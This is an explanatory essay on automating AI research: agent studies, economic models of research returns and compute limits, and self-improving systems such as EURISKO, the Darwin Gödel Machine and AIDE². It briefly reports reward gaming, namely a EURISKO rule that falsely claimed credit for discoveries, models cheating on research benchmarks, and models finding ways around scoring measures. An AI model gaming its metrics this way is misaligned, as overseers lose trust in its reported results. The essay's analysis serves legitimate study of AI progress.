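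The published method was probably in the newer models' training data, but they still did not match it. Fable 5.1 started to implement the method, which works, but gave up after several disappointing experiments. A researcher with better judgment might have suspected a fault in the implementation before abandoning the idea.

Owen and Bye held the models to a difficult standard by comparing them with a published success. Many human attempts to improve training presumably fail and are never published, so a typical researcher with the same budget might also have come up with nothing. The test also covers only one invention so far.

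Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, left still more to the AI. They gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers but none of the findings. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model for tabular data is given unfamiliar data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage and additional credit for processor time to produce a paper fit for a leading AI conference. People who had spent months on the same questions then graded the agents' papers.

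The agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. The only obstacle people had to remove was a bug in the agents' scaffold. Kirgis et al. had surveyed colleagues beforehand, and most expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The graders rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with hypotheses much like the human authors' but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small experiments on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

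The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the faults that the human graders considered most serious. But it listed these faults among many minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of rethinking the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell how good the reviewer's judgment was, because both papers were bad and it might have rejected any paper.

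Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. They might also have favored their own approach to the question. But repeating one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold gave much the same result, so the failure wasn't limited to one model.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) has a far larger sample of more than 90,000 research proposals, which six models wrote from the literature available in 2025. It compared them with papers that human researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the topics and general methods that people went on to use, but rarely the concrete approach. When experts rated the ideas without knowing which came from AI, the AI proposals fell furthest behind the human ones on chance of success. Proposals unlike any human paper did worst, which makes it less likely that the models had spotted good ideas that people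 missed.

Agents can also choose the research question. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents wrote five papers on questions they had chosen. AI reviewers rated the papers borderline or better for a workshop, which is less selective than a main conference, but gave them low marks for novelty and generality. Nobody had checked whether the AI reviewers' standards matched those of human reviewers.

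### Judging an idea before trying it

A researcher who could tell in advance which experiments would fail could skip them. Anthropic tested its models for this ability using sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed a model only the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. It preferred the model's in 51% of comparisons for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and in 64% for Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026.

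The person was at a disadvantage, since Anthropic had chosen moments when people went wrong. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. The models' advice would therefore be more useful the more often researchers go wrong. If Mythos Preview wins 64% of the time when researchers choose badly and 20% when they choose well, they would have to choose badly in about two-thirds of all decisions for it to win half of them. A researcher might still benefit from a second opinion, but would need good judgment to know when to take it.

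In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. To find the right answers, they asked experienced researchers to rate the proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and rate the proposals again. They kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the raters felt confident and the scores were far apart. They estimated that other researchers would agree with these answers 77% of the time. Fable 5 chose the right answer 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

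With so few pairs, each score could easily be off by ten percentage points, so the test can't reliably rank the models. The human standard is also unreliable, because before the discussions researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test can't show that the researchers' favorites would have led to better research.

### Why the results disagree

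| What the AI had to do | What people supplied | What decided success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a training program | The program, checks and timer | The timer | 52 times as fast, against 4 times for a person |
| Choose experiments on a known problem | The problem and the score | The same score on hidden data | 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts |
| The same with the score hidden | The problem | The hidden score | About half as efficient as with the score |
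| Invent a training method | The goal, a starting method and the score | The gain from a published human method | 15% of that gain |
| Answer an open research question | The question | Experts on that question | Two rejections |
| Suggest the next step | The session so far | A model that knew the outcome | Won 64% after human errors and about 20% after good choices |
| Pick the better of two proposals | The proposals | Agreement with researchers | 60%, against 77% for people |

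Progress between models can't explain the whole pattern in the table, even though the models differ in age, because Claude Opus 4.8 had opposite results in two of the studies. When it chose experiments in Jaffe and Sherburn's study, it was 0.84 times as efficient as the best human experts, which is close to parity given the uncertainty. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, it wrote both of the papers that the graders rejected.

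When a model works toward a fixed score, a poor choice of experiment wastes little time, because the score shows the mistake within hours and the model tries something else. On an open question, an agent that drops a good hypothesis after one weak test gets no such signal and may build days of further work on the mistake. The agents in that study did get warnings from reviewers, but they had to work out which ones mattered.

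The attempt to invent a training method shows that a score isn't enough when progress requires something new. A model can work toward a higher score in small steps only if a series of small improvements leads there. Random variation may also raise the score more easily than research does. Jaffe and Sherburn saw little cheating by the newest models. They think this was partly because they had designed the problems to prevent it, which was also work that people had to do in advance.

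The last two rows measure judgment without any feedback, and success in them depends most on opinion, either a model's or a group of researchers'. They give some reason to doubt that AI can direct research alone, but they are weaker evidence than the failures in which someone ran the experiments.

### Is tool-building still the limit?

Writing software tools for research is probably no longer the slowest human step at the companies that use AI most. Nobody has published a breakdown of how researchers there spend their days, so the evidence is indirect. The clearest sign is that Anthropic describes an explosion of new ideas, tools and simulations, many more than its staff can follow up. An engineer at Intel could have a good question but no tool to answer it, whereas Anthropic's staff are now short of time to decide which of their tools and results deserve attention.

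Reviewing tools and choosing what to try both depend on people's ability to tell good work from bad. In ordinary programming, the need for this judgment leaves code waiting for a reviewer. In research, people decide which questions matter and whether an answer is believable, and this seems to be the human step that most limits progress now. AI has been getting better at parts of it very quickly, but mainly where people have already settled how to recognize success.

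Anthropic argues that progress would keep accelerating even if AI never acquired good research taste, because people could spend nearly all their time setting directions. If setting directions used to take a twentieth of a researcher's time and AI did everything else, one person could direct up to twenty times as much work. But this would add parallel projects without necessarily shortening any of them. The calculation also assumes that AI does the reviewing, which still takes up people's time.

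Harris's limit still holds in one respect. A scoring program or a set of correctness checks is itself a tool, and wherever AI did well in these studies, people had built one first. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate they spent about 30 hours designing and building each problem. An agent could have written the code much faster. The slow part is finding a measure that rises only when the research improves, and revising it when a model finds a way around it. AI systems have begun to build such measures, as Opus 5.0 did when it had no score to aim at, but they were less than half as efficient when they had to rely on their own measures.

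## Steps that wait on computers and the physical world

If AI systems could write the tools, review them and choose every experiment instantly, the ten-day round would still take three days, because the computers would still have to run the tool. To shorten those three days, the AI systems would need more computing power, a quicker test or a way to learn more from each run. But finding a quicker test, or an algorithm that needs less computing, is itself research. The speed of the loop therefore depends on how much research can achieve with abundant labor but no more computers, laboratories or factories than before.

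### The research equation

Most economic models of AI research start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology. For AI software it usually means efficiency, so A doubles when a program can do the same job with half the computing power. L is the amount of research labor, and dA/dt is the rate of progress. The other symbols are constants:

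- δ sets the scale, by converting research labor into progress.
- λ measures how well researchers' efforts add up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they are only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, the percentage growth rate that the same researchers can achieve falls by a factor of 2^β.

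When AI does the research, L depends on A, because software that needs half the computing power lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing L with A makes the rate of progress proportional to A^(1+λ−β), which is one version of Yudkowsky's rule F. If λ is larger than β, this rate rises more than proportionally to A, which produces runaway growth. Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research, r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles once. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

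Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate both outcomes with an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next two doublings take six and eighteen papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the next two take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months if the pattern continued.

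### Is the return above 1?

No laboratory has yet had AI systems do research on fixed hardware without people, so nobody can measure r directly. Researchers instead compare how fast software has improved with how fast the human effort behind it has grown. Eth and Davidson used such comparisons to guess that r was between 1 and 4. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where hardware stops growing, because some past progress probably depended on ever larger computers.

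Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, went through the adjustments one by one:

| Adjustment | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after pretraining too | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers have no larger machines to find new algorithms for | 1.7 |
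| The easiest improvements are gone by 2030 | 1.2 |

The estimate nearly triples, then falls by more than two-thirds, ending just above 1. Each adjustment has a reason, but several are rough guesses, and a small change in any of the last three could put r below 1. Davidson and Houlden give a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

Even if 1.2 is right, progress would accelerate only gently. Under their other central assumptions, each doubling would at first take about 97% as long as the one before. Much of the speed in their forecast comes from a single jump, when AI takes over the research and software progress becomes about eight times as fast. They estimate about a 60% chance that a software explosion would squeeze more than three years of AI progress into one.

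*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reached a similar figure from more recent data. Dividing the growth in AI efficiency by the growth in laboratories' staff gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. For an explosion to occur in the model, r must be high enough and AI must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. The second condition seems easier to meet, and no longer applies if people have no tasks left. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, and attributes 45% of the uncertainty in the results to uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving.

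A calculation for today's loop, which still includes people, gives a lower result. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that the loop would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities made research at least 15% more productive. Even using the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, they find a recent increase of only about 9% per point, though they expect this to rise.

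### Unlimited researchers, fixed computers

The research equation has no separate term for computers. A common way to add one is the constant-elasticity production function, which combines research labor, L, with experiment compute, K:

R = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is effective research effort, and it replaces L in the research equation. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labor. The exponent ρ determines how easily compute and labor can replace each other.

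In this example, K and L both start at 1 and have equal weights, so α is 0.5. If ρ is −1, the formula becomes R = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L). As L grows without limit while K stays at 1, 0.5/L approaches zero and R approaches 1/0.5, or 2. An unlimited supply of researchers can therefore at most double the output. If ρ is −0.5, the limit is (1/0.5)², or 4.

| ρ | 10 times the labor | 100 times | A million times | Unlimited |
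|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | No ceiling |

Davidson discusses these ceilings in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and calls the compute problem the best objection to such an explosion. Economists' estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between 2 and 100 times the present pace. Epoch AI had used a value of about −0.4, from American manufacturing, which limits the speedup to sixfold.

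Reaching the ceiling would also end the acceleration, because ideas keep getting harder to find after R stops growing, so the growth rate falls. If ρ is below zero, a software explosion on fixed hardware requires β to be negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu (2025) point out in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that in that case a fixed group of human researchers could have set off the explosion without any AI, which they find fairly implausible.

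The problem remains even if ρ is exactly zero. There is then no ceiling, but better software increases only the labor part of the formula, so r must be multiplied by labor's weight, 1 − α. If companies spend their money efficiently, this weight equals labor's share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training AI models. Tadepalli lists central estimates of r of 0.83 for chess programs, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Multiplying these by a third gives 0.28, 0.42 and 0.63, all well below 1. Davidson and Houlden lower their estimate only from 4 to 3 to account for the same problem, so much of the disagreement about r is about compute.

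### Two answers from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the trade-off in AI research itself. They gathered data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and examined how each company's computing per employee changed as computing got cheaper relative to wages. A company that can easily replace staff with computers should buy a lot more computing when its price falls. They expressed the result as an elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is below 1, extra labor alone can raise output only up to a limit.

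Computing became far cheaper, and the companies bought so much more of it that σ came out at 2.58, which would mean no ceiling. But training runs also grew, so a near-full-scale experiment became more expensive even though each calculation cost less. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-full-scale experiments instead of raw computing power, σ came out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

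The data are too limited to choose between these answers. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research computing was always a third of training computing. This assumption holds constant the number of full-scale experiments, which is one of the two inputs they wanted to compare. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive. They cite a later estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024.

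### Could better software make up for the missing computers?

Davidson doubts that estimates from factories carry over to AI research. They usually come from settings in which the ratio of labor to capital varied about twofold, whereas automating research with AI could multiply labor by a million. They also don't account for how good the workers are. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed that if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one, progress would be about six times as fast.

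He gives most weight to the possibility that some routes to better AI need few compute-intensive experiments. For example, better scaffolds might improve AI a lot, and only one such route has to work. But Ord expects improvements to scaffolds to run out quickly if the model stays the same.

Davidson also argues that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a training method needs half as much, the same chips can run twice as many experiments that produce equally capable models. K then grows along with L, and the ceiling rises. A skeptic might say that only near-full-scale experiments matter, and that these don't come to need less computing power because the full scale keeps growing. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing power, so researchers can run fewer such experiments than ten years ago, yet progress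 hasn't slowed.

This is good evidence that research doesn't need ever more full-scale experiments, but weaker evidence that software would keep improving if those experiments stopped getting bigger. According to research that Cunningham and colleagues cite, improvements in pretraining algorithms have brought gains of about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some algorithms may help only on machines bigger than today's. In the extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping until someone built a larger computer. But companies that kept buying bigger machines had good reason to look for algorithms that suited those machines, and might have found others if they had needed to.

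A later Forethought essay from Davidson's side of the debate accepts that the scale problem could halve r and could "very plausibly" block a software explosion.

Davidson also gives a toy example in which an unlimited number of AI researchers run experiments without computers by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. But AI researchers run on computers too, so doing the arithmetic this way would use more computing power than running the experiment directly. Even in less extreme cases, chips that run AI researchers are unavailable for experiments, so a laboratory with a fixed number of chips has to divide them between coming up with ideas and testing them. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

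Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. In that range, the limit has little effect at first but a large one later. At −0.2, a hundredfold increase in labor still speeds up research sixfold, but a further ten-thousandfold increase speeds it up only another fourfold. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* questions whether any fixed ρ can settle the matter, because the formula is static and an explosion unfolds over time. For example, researchers could change how they work once labor becomes cheap.

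The supply of chips doesn't have to stay fixed either. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), greater economic output pays for more research. In the paper's simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. But companies still have to wait for manufacturers to build the chips they buy.

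### More researchers than anyone can use

Even with plenty of computers, extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work among them. The research equation doesn't include this limit, so with λ at 0.5 it implies that a trillion times as many researchers would immediately make progress a million times as fast.

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) illustrates the limits of adding engineers with a robot factory where engineers are trying to produce robots faster or more cheaply. However many engineers join the team, the factory won't be twice as productive ten minutes later, because they have to find possible improvements, implement them and test them, probably over several rounds. With an accurate enough simulator of the production line, they could test many changes at once. Without one, adding engineers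 can't eliminate the time these successive steps take.

Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, uses the term "parallelization technology" for anything that lets researchers divide their work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. Examples include the simulator and software that coordinates a team of AI agents. At any moment, the speed of research is limited by either the research effort available or the parallelization technology needed to use it, whichever is scarcer.

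In AI research, he sees two obstacles. The first is that experiments have serial depth, so some calculations can't start until others have finished. More chips allow more experiments to run at once, but shortening a single experiment takes faster chips or some other technical advance. The second is coordination, since a million AI researchers need a million useful things to do and some way to learn from one another's results.

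Better software can somewhat reduce serial depth. Eth and Davidson suggest that if training became thirty times as efficient, a developer could cut a two-month training run to a third of its length and still use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model. If developers did this repeatedly, Ord's generation time could keep falling. But they would have to give up some capability each time, and the calculations within a run would still have to happen in sequence.

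Trammell's argument is very close to Harris's. Simulators and coordination software are tools, and someone has to build, test and revise them. Existing tools therefore limit how fast research can go, including research on better tools. If Trammell is right, some of the limit Harris described would remain even if no people were involved in the research.

Intel had already run into the problem when programmers took years to learn how to divide simulations among many processors. The processors were the research input, and the missing software was the parallelization technology. An AI system could remove the shortage of skilled programmers, but it would still have to try a way of dividing the work to find out what was wrong with it. Harris's account doesn't show how much of the delay came from the shortage and how much from the need to run such trials.

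What happens to an intelligence explosion depends on how fast parallelization technology improves, and Trammell distinguishes three cases. They are easiest to see in Eth and Davidson's example, where the same chips run twice as many AI researchers after each doubling of efficiency, but the next doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers:

- If coordination improves fast enough to keep every researcher usefully busy, each doubling takes 75% as long as the last. The explosion happens as before.
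- If the number of researchers who can usefully work at once grows only 1.75-fold each time, each doubling takes 86% as long as the last. The explosion still happens, but later.
- If that number grows 1.5-fold, every doubling takes equally long. Progress may be much faster than it was with human researchers, but it doesn't accelerate.

If the number grew by less than 1.5-fold, progress in this example would slow down, even though the supply of researchers kept doubling.

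Trammell thinks parallelization technology usually kept up with the number of researchers in the past, when that number grew slowly. Replacing people with AI might bring a large one-time improvement, because copies of a model can share code and experiment logs without years of training. But copies have the same blind spots. He suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did. AI systems could become more varied or more intelligent, and neither improvement depends on running more copies.

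To find out how much room there is, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently. Researchers would look for the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work, then improve the parallelization technology by giving the agents better coordination tools and measure how far that point moves. Because NanoGPT trains quickly, the experiment would probably be more informative about coordination than about the serial depth of a months-long training run.

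### When can thinking replace an experiment?

Some physical experiments take a fixed amount of time. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the news outlet Transformer, gives the example of drugs that slow aging, where an AI system might have to wait sixty years to learn which ones work. Transformer found that even people who expect very fast AI progress mostly accept that there will be delays like this. These delays matter less for AI that only rewrites its own software than for AI that needs better chips, since a new manufacturing process requires fabrication experiments like those at Intel.

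How much these delays slow research as a whole depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion (2025)* combines thinking with physical work and equipment as the research models do when ρ is zero. It gives thinking a weight of 0.7 because labor makes up about 70% of research and development spending in official American figures. If λ is 1, a thousand times as much thinking would then speed up research about 126-fold. With the same weights but ρ at −1, no amount of thinking could speed it up more than 3.3-fold. We can't tell from spending shares which value of ρ is closer to the truth.

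Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for the optimistic end in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They concede that Amdahl's law limits the gains from a faster mind, just as a faster car shortens the drive to the grocery store but not the time spent shopping.

But they think a faster mind could also spend less time waiting for experiments. It might find the answer in existing observations or use a simulation. It might replace one slow, reliable test with many quick, less reliable ones run side by side, or run several tests at once and separate the results afterward. It could build better instruments. If an answer wasn't worth waiting for, it could design something that would work either way, and they give the example of GPS satellites, which carried one clock that used Einstein's theory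 of relativity and another that didn't.

Their historical example is the Human Genome Project, which was supposed to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion but finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Most of the mapping took place in the last two years, with improved methods and equipment, which shows how much better instruments can speed up an experiment. But the project had been running for about eleven years before those tools were ready. AI might have developed them sooner, though Harris thought that building tools of this sort was what held progress back.

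The same is true of their point about relativity. They note that a civilization with spaceflight could test Einstein's theory in less than a day by comparing clocks on satellites. The test is quick for anyone who already has satellites and accurate clocks. They also argue that careful thinkers could have accepted the theory before the eclipse observations of 1919, because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory did not. Here thinking did replace a new experiment, but only because astronomers had already measured the orbit precisely enough to reveal the oddity.

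### What it takes to trust a simulator

Simulation is probably the most promising of these replies, since a computer can run thousands of simulated experiments in the time of one real one. AlphaZero, an AI system from DeepMind, mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. The rules of chess are completely known, so its simulated games were the same as real ones. Self-driving cars, which Transformer offers as a contrast, have taken decades. A simulated street can only be as accurate as its designers' knowledge of roads, weather and other drivers.

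A simulator can therefore replace an experiment when its designers know the rules that govern the result, have measured the quantities those rules use, and have enough computing power to calculate it. Harris's chip simulations met these conditions only approximately, so engineers left a safety margin. Simulations that were accurate for one generation of chips were also not guaranteed to be accurate for the next.

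Checking a simulator also takes real experiments. Suppose engineers want to be 95% confident that theirs misjudges fewer than one design in a hundred. They would have to build about 300 randomly chosen designs and find that it had judged every one correctly. They could build the designs at the same time, but they would still have to wait for the length of one real test. The check would also apply only to designs like the ones they had built. If the AI system used the simulator to find something radically new, it would need fresh measurements to check the result. A better theory can reduce the number of tests, and a very intelligent system might have much better theories than people do, but it would have to test those as well.

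AI researchers face the same problem when they use small training runs to predict large ones. This can work very well. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, as Eth and Davidson note. But such predictions rely on patterns found by training models of many sizes, and a new method may not follow those patterns. The Claude agents that did so well at training a strong model with a weaker supervisor found a method that did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and someone had to try it at full scale to learn this.

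### Data from outside the laboratory

Progress may also wait on real-world data, because an AI system that is excellent at AI research may know little about running a chip factory. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026), a former researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, argues that automating research and development isn't enough to lead quickly to AI that surpasses people at everything. He told Transformer that much of the necessary knowledge exists only in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has done yet. He thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, developers would need months of recordings to begin with, and their first attempt to use them would fail.

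Generating the data by computer doesn't obviously help. A model may need realistic examples of a messy real situation to learn how it works, and until it has learned that, it can't produce realistic examples itself.

Forethought replies that this assumes AI will keep learning as inefficiently as it does now. A teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours, so it must be possible to learn from far less data. If automated researchers discovered a method that learned as efficiently as people do, a few months of real-world data might be enough. The method could also work in fields where nobody had tested it, just as AlphaZero's learning method produced networks that mastered chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess is useless at Go.

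The essay admits that two data problems would slow AI research itself. AI has learned from human experts, but once it is better than they are, it has to produce better examples than any that exist. It has also learned today's methods from millions of human-written explanations and programs, and nothing comparable would exist for methods it had just invented. But Forethought argues that these problems make every step harder by about the same proportion, so progress would still accelerate even if each step took 50% longer.

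That conclusion depends on the delay being proportional to the length of each round. If successive rounds take 12, 6 and 3 months, and keep halving, the total never exceeds 24 months. Making each round 50% longer raises that limit to 36 months. But if each round instead needs an extra month to collect real-world data, and nobody can shorten that month, the rounds take 13, 7 and 4 months, and so on, and never less than one month. This minimum rules out infinite progress by a fixed date.

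Forethought's assumption is fairly reasonable for AI research. Automated researchers would produce much of their own data as they worked, and they could try a new method on the same computers they used to invent it. The assumption is less reasonable for a chip factory or a drug trial, where data arrives only as fast as the process runs.

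## Systems that revise their own tools

An AI agent that rewrites its own scaffold avoids most of these delays. It needs no factory or drug trial, it can test a change within hours, and nobody has to write the code or approve each version. If people were the only reason tool-building was slow, such agents should already be improving faster and faster, and researchers have now built enough of them to check whether they are.

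### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wrote the best-known early example, EURISKO, around 1981. The program used heuristics, which are rules of thumb for deciding what to try, such as looking at extreme cases of any idea that has proved useful. Lenat stored the rules in the same form as the ideas they worked on, so rules could also rewrite other rules. EURISKO credited each rule for the discoveries it led to.

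With EURISKO's help, Lenat won a national tournament in a space-battle game in 1981 and again in 1982, using fleets that experienced players would never have designed. He claimed about 60% of the credit because he had weeded out the program's bad results.

虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese history of self-improving AI, describes a famous fault in the program. One rule earned credit by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of other successful rules, though it had discovered nothing.

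EURISKO stalled after its promising start. Lenat and his colleague John Seely Brown later argued that small changes to a rule tend to produce useful new rules only where the notation suits the subject. Elsewhere, most changes produced nonsense until someone devised a better notation, a tool EURISKO couldn't make for itself. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky similarly thought the program could edit its own rules but lacked the insight to find the few good edits among a huge number of bad ones.

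### How a round works today

Language models supply some of that insight, because they can read a program and suggest changes that make sense. A round now usually goes like this:

1. The model reads the current version of a program, along with earlier attempts and their scores.
2. It writes a change.
3. The loop runs the changed program on a set of test tasks and scores the results.
4. If the score beats the best so far, the changed program becomes the new starting point. Otherwise the loop discards it but keeps a record.

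The agent that found improvements Karpathy had missed when working by hand ran a loop of this kind, which he called autoresearch. According to *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*, the agent could edit only one file of training code, each training run lasted five minutes, and Karpathy had locked the evaluation. In two days the agent ran about 700 experiments and found 20 useful changes. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the same 20 changes made a larger model train 11% faster.

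Some critics told Karpathy that AI laboratories had automated such searches for years. He answered that the older methods were far weaker, because they could not write arbitrary code or learn from previous experiments. But as Kahn points out, the agent was improving a much smaller model and not itself, so none of the 20 changes made the agent a better researcher.

### Programs that improve the improver

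In 2023, Eric Zelikman and colleagues built the Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, which starts with a short program called an improver. Given another program and a way to score it, the improver uses a language model to generate several possible improvements and returns the highest-scoring one. They then gave the improver its own code to improve. The model generated versions that used standard search methods, such as genetic algorithms, which combine parts of successful attempts.

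Researchers tested each new improver on the same unseen tasks. Average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models (*Dalek*, 2026). The loop and the tests were identical, so whether the system got better at improving programs depended on the model it used.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues built in 2025, lets a coding agent edit its own code and then tests each new version on programming tasks. It keeps an archive of earlier versions instead of only the best one, so a change that looks unpromising can still lead to improvements later. Over 80 rounds, the share of real software bugs it fixed on the SWE-bench test rose from 20% to 50%. One run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000. The final agent also outperformed the initial one when Zhang and colleagues ran both on other models.

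Because the agent edits itself, better programming might also make it better at editing. To test this, Zhang and colleagues ran the same loop with the editing agent frozen, and it did worse than the loop whose editor could change. This suggests that the feedback helps, but the two loops soon had different programs to work on, so the comparison can't show that a later editor would beat an earlier one given the same program.

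AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind described in a 2025 white paper, improves programs that the company uses to build and run AI. It found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centers, which recovered about 0.7% of the company's computing power. It also simplified a circuit for a future AI chip and sped up a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. If the calculation became 1.23 times as fast, Amdahl's law implies that it had taken up only about a twentieth of the training time, which is why the total saving was so small.

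AlphaEvolve helps improve the Gemini models that write its proposals, so it indirectly improves itself. But Google DeepMind called the gains moderate and said they take months to reach the next version of AlphaEvolve. A person also has to supply the starting program and the code that scores it.

### Eight days of AIDE²

The best-documented loop of this kind from the second half of 2026 is AIDE², from the company Weco AI. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) began with a simple research agent and had a second agent, the editor, rewrite its code. Each new version worked on a fixed set of research tasks, such as training models and improving other agents' scaffolds. Every task had a fixed budget in dollars, so a version couldn't win by spending more. Each version could see one score while it worked, but whether the editor kept it depended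 on a hidden score.

The editor made 99 rewrites in eight days, about one every two hours, and kept seven. The hidden grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749.

The changes would make sense to a human researcher. The original agent always built on its best solution so far and reread its whole history at each step. The final version alternates between five research strategies and works from short summaries, which made its prompts 7 to about 50 times shorter. When money was the limit, this left more for experiments. On four outside benchmarks, including a weather forecasting one unlike any of the original tasks, the final version matched or beat the agent Weco's staff had built.

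But throughout those eight days, the human-built agent did the editing, and it ran on a stronger model than the agents it edited. Each accepted rewrite gave the editing agent a better program to start from but did not make it better at rewriting.

Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they called an ignition test, which compared version 47 of the improved agent with the human-built editor. Both editors started by rewriting version 47, and each had three runs of 50 rewrites. The average final grades were 0.780 with the improved editor and 0.782 with the human-built one. The improved editor got close to its final grade after about 20 rewrites, compared with about 40 for the other. That could mean it was twice as fast, but the runs varied so much that the researchers called the result inconclusive, and settling the question would have cost too much.

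A tie would also not show whether version 47 edits better than the simple agent it came from, because nobody tried the simple agent as an editor. Version 47 might edit much better than that agent and still do no better than one that took people two years to develop.

### Does a better tool speed up the next improvement?

In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) call the right experiment a swap test. Researchers give an earlier and a later improver the same program to work on and the same budget, then compare the results on tasks neither improver used. This is a perturbation test in which the improver is the tool supplied.

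Chen and colleagues read 90 studies whose authors described their systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claimed to have produced a better improver, but only four ran a swap test with matched budgets. Most of the others compared whole runs with and without a changing improver, as Zhang and colleagues did, or compared their system with a different method. *FreeEvolve* (2026) similarly notes that most studies check whether the finished agent works elsewhere, but not whether the procedure that produced it does.

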